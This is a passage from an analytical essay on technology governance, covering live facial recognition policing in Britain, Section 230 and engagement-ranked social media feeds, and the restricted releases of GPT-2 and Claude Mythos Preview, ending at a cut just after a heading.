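Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner supported by the human rights group Liberty, took South Wales Police to court over two of its deployments. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled both unlawful. The force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It had not adequately assessed the risks to people's data, and it had accepted the developer's assurances about bias without seeing evidence.

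The ruling left police a way to keep using live facial recognition, because forces could correct each fault the court found by writing clearer policies and doing better tests. The College of Policing issued national guidance, and the Met adopted a revised policy in September 2024.

### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, instead of in vans. Officers monitored them remotely and switched them on only when colleagues were in the street to respond. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the Met reported one false alert, which did not lead to an arrest (Computer Weekly, *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, 2026).

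The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites Met figures showing that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21 per cent lower. The Met says facial recognition has led to about 2,500 arrests across London since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

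These arrests are the strongest part of the police case. Officers can't memorise thousands of faces, and some of the people they found were wanted for very serious crimes. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because a comparison with the previous year can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of extra officers or a wider trend. The Met had also not released its full evaluation when Statewatch asked for it.

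A trial by London's railway police had similar accuracy but a very different result. It cost £320,000 and led to no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The table compares the trial with the other London figures. The number of false alerts for 2025 comes from The Record, and the other 2025 figures come from South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

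| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met trials, 2016–2019 | about 18,260 | at least 17 | 9 |
| Met, all of 2025 | more than 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Croydon pilot, 2025–26 | more than 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Rail trial | more than 500,000 | 1 | none directly |

False alerts fell from more than 900 per million faces in the first trials to between two and four. Arrests per million faces did not rise. They were about 490 in the trials (based on only nine arrests), about 370 in Croydon and about 290 across London in 2025. The comparison is rough because the places and watchlists differed, but it suggests that the Met makes more arrests than it used to mainly because it scans many more people.

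Other forces are also expanding their use of live facial recognition. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50, enough for every force in England and Wales to have at least one. In May the Met used the system to police a protest for the first time, as South Wales Police had done during its trials.

### How many false alerts to expect

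Police forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. At the Croydon rate of one false alert per 470,000 faces, the expected number of false alerts from those scans would be about 18.

A single false alert is not much to base a rate on, since the Met may have been lucky. If false alerts occur independently and a pilot like Croydon's would produce 5.57 of them on average, there is still a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one or none. This makes 5.57 the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average when one false alert has been observed. At that rate, 8.6 million scans would produce about 102 false alerts. At the lower end, they would produce less than one. The Met's 2025 rate, 12 false alerts in more than three million faces, would imply about 30 nationally, which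 is well inside the range.

All these estimates assume that other forces use the same threshold and watchlists of the same size, under similar conditions, such as lighting and camera angles. Watchlist size matters a great deal. In tests published in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory found that at a threshold of 0.6 the software falsely matched one person in 60,000 when the watchlist held 1,000 pictures, and one in 6,000 when it held 10,000. At the second rate, 8.6 million scans would produce more than 1,400 false alerts. The Met has reported a much lower rate on the street, perhaps because its threshold or conditions differ from those in the tests.

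The tests also show that false matches currently discourage police from using much longer watchlists. British police hold more than 19 million custody pictures, which they already search to identify people in recorded images. If false matches kept rising in proportion to the length of the list, comparing a crowd with the whole archive would produce a false alert for roughly one passer-by in three, an unworkable rate for any force. The errors that critics complain about therefore also limit what the police can do, and better software would make longer lists practical.

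### Objections that better software doesn't answer

In 2019 critics could reasonably object that most of the Met's alerts were wrong, but POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Errors made up about 0.5 per cent of alerts and 0.0003 per cent of faces, so the error rate is now low by either measure. Statewatch, which opposes most uses of the technology, concedes that arguments about bias caused by inaccuracy will probably become less convincing. Critics who relied on the eight correct alerts out of 42 were judging the technology by its pilot, as its supporters often do, and they had focused on a fault that engineers could fix.

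Accuracy still matters. Computer Weekly reports that Essex Police halted its deployments because of the risk of bias and inaccuracy, and South East Londoner found that the Met's system still flagged black Londoners disproportionately in 2025. Better matching may not remove that disparity, because if black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, correct alerts will also flag them disproportionately.

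The objection to mass identification would apply even to a system that made no errors, because the police check everybody who walks past to find one wanted person. In 2025 they made about three arrests for every 10,000 faces checked. Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026), which several civil society groups signed, bases its case on privacy, free expression and free association. Its signatories ask for limits comparable to those in European law, although many of them think the risks are unacceptable in many contexts.

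The police can reasonably reply that the system deletes the template of anyone it doesn't match, so most people lose their anonymity for a moment and leave no biometric record. Whether that is enough depends on whether the harm comes from keeping the data or from the check itself. Jack Coulson, Big Brother Watch's head of advocacy, objects to the check itself, arguing that people who have done nothing wrong should not have to identify themselves to the police. On that view, greater accuracy makes things worse, because a system that reliably finds wanted people could just as reliably find anyone else whose picture the police added to the watchlist.

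Both sides say the public agrees with them. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, says that about 80 per cent of Londoners support the technology. Liberty's *Facial Recognition* cites a Deltapoll survey from July 2026 in which more people opposed than supported its present use in high streets and town centres, and 41 per cent wanted it used only once laws were in place. In another survey, by the facial-recognition company Face Int, 66 per cent of Londoners called the technology a step towards a surveillance society. These results are compatible, because people can want the police to use the technology to catch rapists and still dislike how widely they use it. The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that Londoners support the aim, but weaker evidence that they support scanning every busy street.

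### The High Court and the West End

Thompson brought his case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Met's 2024 policy left officers too free to decide where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition, but not that the technology is always unlawful. The policy allows deployments at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, holding that the policy's rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions and had corrected the faults identified in *Bridges*.

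The High Court also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*. This seems right for any one passer-by, because the system still checks a face and then deletes the data. It is less convincing for London as a whole, where the Met went from about 18,000 scans in all its trials to more than 3.5 million in a single year. But the case was about whether the policy was clear, and the judges refused to admit expert reports on the system's geographical reach and effectiveness. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the arrests justified scanning so many people. In *Chatrie*, two months later, the American justices gave more weight to what a whole system made possible. Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial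 recognition*).

In June the Met said it would put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and extend their use across the city from 2027. It could move the cameras as crime patterns changed. Rowley argued that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (AFP, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). The Met announced the expansion after the government had promised legislation but before Parliament had seen a bill.

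### The proposed law

The government opened a consultation in December 2025 and published its proposals on 4 November 2026. A new independent watchdog would oversee how police use such technologies, and in extreme cases it could ask a court to stop a force from using them. Independent testers would have to check the tools for bias by age, gender and race. Police and businesses would each have their own legal code of practice. A specific law would allow police to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. That may not rule out much in the West End, where some wanted person could nearly always be present on a busy day.

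The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) covers "similar technologies" as well as facial recognition, and says the framework should support the adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance tools. The consultation had asked about tools that recognise a person's voice or walk, infer emotions or identify objects, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025).

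The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) had recommended defining the law's scope by what a tool does, such as identifying, monitoring or profiling people, whatever technology it uses. Like Scalia's rule for sensors aimed at houses, such a law could apply to devices that don't exist yet. It would still need limits on scale, because it would otherwise treat a van that scans a few thousand faces the same as a network that scans millions.

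William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he predicted that police would increasingly build facial recognition into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones, so he called it essential that Parliament be able to add other technologies to the framework later. He also listed what the government had yet to explain, including how it would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Without those details, it is hard to tell how strictly future technologies would be controlled, even with the promise that the framework will cover them.

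The government plans to make the measures law through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster wrote. On 25 November, almost seven years after the Met permanently adopted live facial recognition, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The inquiry will examine whether tools such as live facial recognition are delivering the intended benefits (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

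## Social media under laws written for online bulletin boards

Ten years after the first trial of live facial recognition, Britain still had no specific law on it. American lawmakers, by contrast, legislated early for online services, and the services they knew soon faded away. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, when many Americans went online by telephone through a subscription service such as CompuServe, Prodigy or America Online (AOL). Subscribers could post messages on electronic bulletin boards, each devoted to a subject such as investment, and choose which boards to read. The company stored the messages and sometimes deleted one, but it did not predict which message would hold a particular reader's attention.

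### The CompuServe and Prodigy rulings

Under American defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints even if nobody there noticed the statement. A distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In the 1990s, courts had to decide which of the two an online service resembled.

*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned a newsletter on CompuServe's Journalism Forum. An independent contractor ran the forum, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before it appeared. The judge ruled for CompuServe, finding that it had no more editorial control over the newsletter than "a public library, book store, or newsstand" (quoted by the Digital Media Law Project).

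Four years later, a New York judge ruled the other way in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (Ain, 1995). Somebody had used Prodigy's Money Talk board to accuse Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of criminal fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family-oriented service, used software to screen messages for offensive language, and had volunteers and contractors who could delete messages they disliked. The judge held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher. The company objected that nobody could check 60,000 messages a day by hand, and asked him not to decide questions affecting a developing medium without a fuller record. He replied, in effect, that if customers wanted a controlled service they would pay for it, and the company would have to accept the legal risk.

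After these two rulings, a company that deleted obscene messages was in more legal danger than one that never looked at its boards. Ain noted that Congress was already considering a bill that might override his decision, and Congress overrode it within nine months.

### Section 230 and the broad reading in *Zeran*

The law appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its central rule is that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided. A second rule protects companies that remove material in good faith. People remain responsible for what they write themselves, and the immunity doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims.

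Congress also considered how online services would mature. It found that they gave users a great degree of control over what they received, with "the potential for even greater control in the future as technology develops". Lawmakers imagined that readers and parents would have better filters.

Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) wrote the first federal appeals ruling on the law, in *Zeran v. America Online*. He also dissented in the Baltimore aerial surveillance case 24 years later. In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone used an AOL board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who lived in Seattle and had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran complained to AOL the same day, but more advertisements appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call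 about every two minutes.

Zeran argued that Congress had protected online services only as publishers, and that AOL should still be liable as a distributor because he had told it about the messages. Wilkinson held that distributors are one type of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL in both roles. He also reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint and make a quick legal judgement. Since it could be sued for leaving a message up but not for taking one down, it would delete whatever people complained about.

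That is a good argument, and it is even stronger for a service with billions of posts. But the ruling left Zeran with nobody to sue over the messages, since he said AOL's poor records had made it impossible to find out who wrote them. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critical commentary, argues that Wilkinson went well beyond both the statute and its legislative history, since Congress had wanted to encourage screening. *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* (Carome, Jain and Coleman, 2010) reports that courts across the country nevertheless consistently followed his reading. Carome and Jain had represented AOL in the case, but their account of its influence is accurate.

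Wilkinson reasoned that no online service of the time could screen each of its millions of messages. That is less true now. Large platforms use software to analyse every post before choosing whom to show it to, so they no longer merely store what they cannot examine. His worry about complaints still applies, because judging whether a post is defamatory is much harder than predicting whether somebody will comment on it.

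### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006. It gathered friends' activity onto one page, and over the following years the company came to rely on machine learning to put the posts in order. Systems of this kind collect the posts a user could see, predict how likely that user is to react to each one in various ways, and combine the predictions into a score:

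*score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)*

The user sees the posts with the highest scores first. The probabilities come from past behaviour, while the company's staff choose the weights.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported the point system behind this change, based on internal documents it had obtained. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how closely the people were connected.

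Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday picture and a 0.5 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The picture scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.35. The user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post about a political quarrel, a 4 per cent chance of choosing an emoji and a 3 per cent chance of writing a substantial comment. That post scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.15. The user is four times less likely to like the post than the picture, but the post appears well above it, even if nobody at the company prefers quarrels.

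People also adapt their posts to the weights. According to the *Journal*, a political party in Poland told Facebook that the change had caused its posts to go from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent negative. This is the party's own account, and politicians have other reasons to attack each other, but Facebook's researchers took such complaints seriously enough to report them internally.

The weights that rank posts are unusually easy to change for such a widespread technology. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Collingridge expected a mature technology to be expensive to alter, but this change to one setting took effect for everybody at once. People outside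 the company could not see or change the setting.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The United Nations' fact-finding mission reported the following year that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective.

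Facebook commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The consultants found that people had used the platform to spread hate and that posts were linked to offline violence. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this.

Both reports support the conclusion that Facebook expanded into Myanmar much faster than it learned to supervise what people posted there. Few people in the country had internet access before 2011, but by 2018 Facebook had nearly 20 million users there. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

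It is less clear how much the ranking of posts contributed. Facebook's 2018 weights cannot have caused the 2017 violence, but the company already ranked posts by predicted engagement before then. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that the algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. But army officers ran pages under false names, and they would probably have reached many people through a chronological feed too. The UN mission asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to real violence.

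### What three experiments found

Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a feed can separate the feed's effect from everything else happening at the time, which case histories like Myanmar's can't do. Facebook took part in three very large experiments of this kind.

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed a message about voting to almost every adult American who logged in. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the results. About 60 million people saw a reminder with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Some 611,000 saw the same reminder without the friends, and 613,000 saw no message. The experiment involved more people than were using the internet when Wilkinson decided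 *Zeran*.

The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who saw nothing. The reminder without faces made no measurable difference. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message had brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends.

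In the second experiment, on mood, Facebook left some posts containing positive or negative words out of the feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that users who saw fewer positive posts went on to use about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect. The study caused an outcry, mainly because Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent. The outcry made the finding sound more alarming than it was, since the changes were minute and a count of emotional words is a rough guide to how people feel.

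*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment by academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, on how the feed is ranked. They recruited 23,391 consenting users of Facebook and 21,373 of Instagram, and for three months around the 2020 election they gave some of them a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, about a fifth less on Facebook. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

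This is good evidence that switching an individual adult to a chronological feed for three months does little to political attitudes, but it doesn't show that ranking has had little effect on politics. The participants' friends, newspapers and politicians were still responding to ranked feeds, and an experiment on individuals cannot undo a party's decision to post more attacks. In a 2024 response, Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed during the study differed somewhat from the usual one. In a later experiment on X (formerly Twitter), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect. When they moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days, feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

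### A small effect and a very large audience

A pilot of ordinary size would probably have missed the effect of the 2010 voting message. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

*n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²*

Here *p* is the rate that researchers are trying to change and *d* is the size of the change. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a turnout near 50 per cent and a change of 0.39 points, n is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0039², or about 263,000. (The 16 is a rounded figure, and the more exact 15.7 gives about 258,000.)

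With 10,000 people in each group, which most researchers would consider a large study, the chance of detecting the effect is about 9 per cent. Researchers running such a pilot would probably report that the message does nothing. Yet if the same effect held for all 60 million people who saw the friends' faces, it would produce about 234,000 votes. Even the lower estimate of 60,000 from Bond and colleagues is far larger than the winning margin in some elections.

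The 2010 experiment was less able to detect small changes than its total size suggests. Facebook withheld the message from only one user in a hundred, and the voting records covered only about a tenth of the users, which leaves roughly 63,000 people to compare with everybody else. A group of that size gives about an even chance of detecting a change of 0.39 points. Even if the chronological feed study had divided its 23,391 Facebook users equally, it could reliably have detected only a change of about 1.8 points or more in a rate near 50 per cent. Adjusting for what the researchers knew about each person could lower that threshold, but probably not enough to find an effect as small as that of the voting message.

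Extra votes change a result only if they favour one side. In 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described how a company could remind only the likely supporters of one candidate to vote. The system Facebook had already used could do this with no new software except a way to guess each user's politics, though nobody has shown that Facebook did it.

### Do recommendations count as somebody else's speech?

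The U.S. Supreme Court first took up the question of whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), more than 25 years after Congress passed the law. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed in the Paris attacks of November 2015, argued that YouTube had helped Islamic State by recommending its videos.

The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, wrote in a brief supporting Google that they had meant the law to apply to later services as well as those of 1996, and that recommendation systems developed directly from the ways early services selected content. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that also supported Google, however, told the Court that Congress could not have envisioned today's internet, and that Congress, not the judges, should decide how far the immunity goes.

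The text of the law gives Wyden and Cox some support. Its definition of an online service includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so Congress plainly had selection by computer in mind. Their case is weaker on the purpose of that selection, because the law's findings describe technology that gives users more control over what they see, whereas an engagement ranking makes most of the choices for them. Congress could have intended the law to cover future services and still misjudged what those services would do.

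The Court avoided interpreting Section 230 because it decided in a companion case that the claims of aiding terrorism were too weak. In *Wyden Statement on Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh Opinions*, Wyden welcomed this as proof that such lawsuits would fail even without the law he had co-written, which is true of many of them but not all.

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died after copying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's software had put a video of the challenge on her personal feed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let part of her mother's lawsuit proceed. The court relied on a Supreme Court opinion from earlier that summer, which treated the way platforms compile their feeds as expression that the First Amendment protects. The appeals judges reasoned that if a feed is the company's own expression,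 it is not information from somebody else, so Section 230 does not apply.

It does seem unfair for a company to call a feed its own speech when a state tries to regulate it and other people's speech when a parent sues, but *Anderson* comes close to restoring the ruling against Prodigy. Publishers choose what to carry, and Congress passed Section 230 to stop courts from treating online services as publishers for doing the same. Removing dangerous videos is also part of compiling a feed, so on a broad reading of *Anderson* a platform that removes them could lose its protection too. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, ruled for Facebook in a lawsuit over its recommendations to the man who murdered nine people in a Charleston church.

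### The 2026 trials over addictive design

Other plaintiffs avoided the question by suing over features that work the same way whatever the posts contain. At a Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley argued that endless scrolling and autoplaying videos had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the defendants repeatedly objected that her lawyers were straying into the content of posts. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case brought by the state. Meta is appealing the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal in New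 Mexico too.

Kaley's trial was a bellwether, a test case that judges choose from many similar ones to show both sides how juries are likely to decide. More than 3,000 cases are pending in California's state courts, and a federal proceeding combines over 3,000 more. Most of the later test cases have ended without a verdict. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers in November, in the week opening statements were due. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told Bansal that the trials were supposed to serve as a statistical sample, which is of little use if the parties keep withdrawing from it.

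By far the largest settlement came on 26 August, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general of states and territories and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The company's revenue for 2025 was $201 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether the states persuade Meta's competitors to make similar commitments. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later has a similar clause, under which TikTok pays $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough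 other states settle.

Meta's promises concern the design of the service. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can change; a block on use from midnight until six in the morning; no push notifications during school hours; and the option of a non-personalised feed. The 2020 experiment suggests that people who choose such a feed will spend less time on it, but the participants were adults, and the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

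The verdicts and settlements do not prove that social media has damaged a generation's mental health, because a jury decides only one person's case and a settlement does not establish what caused the harm. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defences, because it is hard to show that one particular feature harmed one particular user. He thinks they are settling because they are unsympathetic defendants who fear an enormous award. The appeals may produce a ruling on whether Section 230 protects endless scrolling. Until they do, the central rule of 1996 still stands, and a whole industry has been built on it. Families who sue over chatbots are now testing whether the rule protects software that writes its own messages.

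### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further than the American settlements. Since 10 December 2025, it has required services including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from holding an account. Services that do not comply face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and their parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies could identify many young users once the law required it, but it is weaker evidence of how many children stopped using social media. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so the total must include many dormant and duplicate accounts, and it leaves out children who opened a new account with a false date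 of birth. Children can also still watch some videos without logging in.

Researchers will need longer to establish whether the limit improves sleep, schoolwork or mental health, particularly because it began everywhere in Australia on the same day, leaving no comparison group in the country. The regulator is working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab on a longer evaluation, and the law requires an independent review within two years of the limit taking effect.

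## Two restricted AI releases: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Police forces and social media companies mostly put their systems into use before anyone had worked out what they might become. AI developers have twice done nearly the opposite, holding back a language model because of what it might make possible. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, withheld a text generator called GPT-2, and many AI researchers laughed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at breaking into software. Two of Anthropic's co-founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had put their names to OpenAI's 2019 announcement.

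### Four versions of GPT-2

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the model could then continue from an opening sentence for a page or more. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, more than ten times as many as the model before it.

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes GPT-2, an impressive but erratic language model. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI thought people might use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people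 into giving away passwords). It therefore published only a small version and withheld the full model's weights, the parameter values anyone would need to run it. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish increasingly large versions. MIT Technology Review described this as a revised position, though OpenAI later called it the original plan. The table lists the four versions and, for the three largest, the credibility scores that Cornell University researchers obtained by asking people to rate text from each.

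| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The last doubling in size raised the score by only 0.19, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model. That was fair as a judgement of how far readers would believe GPT-2's news articles, but it was a poor guide to larger models, because a rating of this kind has a ceiling. In an earlier Cornell survey that OpenAI cited in August, 72 per cent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, but only 83 per cent found real articles from *The New York Times* credible. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. These credibility ratings would also have hardly changed if a model had become much better at some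 other task.

OpenAI also looked for misuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of the model further on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed what GPT-2 could be made to do, but not that any extremist group was using it.

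Machine-written text was hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 of the human-written ones. The Met had the same difficulty with its early facial recognition alerts.

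For nine months the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, so a lack of misuse during monitoring could not show what people would do with the full model. But other organisations could also build it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

### The ridicule

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web, which collected such reactions, described the affair as a research institute changing the size of a text generator. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the results early while no researcher he knew of had been able to examine the large model. In November, Gizmodo quoted another researcher, Delip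 Rao, who believed people had used the words "too dangerous" without much thought or experiment.

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, gave a more careful response in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He reported that most academics in the field thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that the secrecy was a bid for attention. He agreed that it contained no real algorithmic advance, but thought the academics had missed the point. What it could do stunned laypeople, and in the history of technology, showing that a problem can be solved has often been harder than doing the engineering.

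Howard was undecided about withholding the model. He estimated that another organisation could train an equivalent for about $100,000, but this would probably take at least a couple of months. The delay would give people time to prepare, but it would not stop the attacker he considered most likely, a foreign government already running a disinformation campaign. Withholding the model would mainly exclude people with little money, including many who might have built defences or wanted to understand what it could do.

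### Three claims about GPT-2

The argument mixed up three claims: that GPT-2 was dangerous, that its successors would be, and that developers needed practice in deciding what to release. OpenAI hardly made the first. Even The Next Web, while mocking OpenAI, reported that its representatives said they were worried about text generators in general and just weren't certain that this one was harmless. But many readers saw only headlines about an AI too dangerous to release.

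Later events count against the idea that GPT-2 was dangerous. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and there is no well-known case of serious harm from it. By 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20 and that much larger models were openly available (Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*). Small-scale misuse might have escaped notice, because people don't recognise a successful fake article as fake. But if the model had made large disinformation campaigns much easier, somebody would probably have found one by now.

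The warning about successors has held up much better, although OpenAI's 2019 list, which was concerned with deceptive text, left out the most serious danger: software that finds security flaws and works out how to exploit them. A code-completion tool that a company built on GPT-2 in the summer of 2019 gave a faint hint of this, but predicting Mythos from it would have been bold. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that by 2026 the International AI Safety Report had moved from discussing AI's cyber risks in largely hypothetical terms to describing real incidents, such as state-level actors using AI for partly autonomous attacks.

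In a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, Clark compared the decision to trading in financial markets, where somebody can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the timing right. That seems a fair description of 2019. But a forecast that is right about the direction can still do damage if its date is wrong, because people who hear it too early may stop listening.

There is also a case for practising on a model that was probably safe. Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their own model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, notes that staged release was controversial but that some still recommend it. It also describes a failure in 2022, when Stability AI offered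 its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, which leaked 12 days later. Practice exposed the weak points of staged release, but it is hard to tell whether it improved developers' decisions, because they also respond to what their competitors publish.

### Project Glasswing

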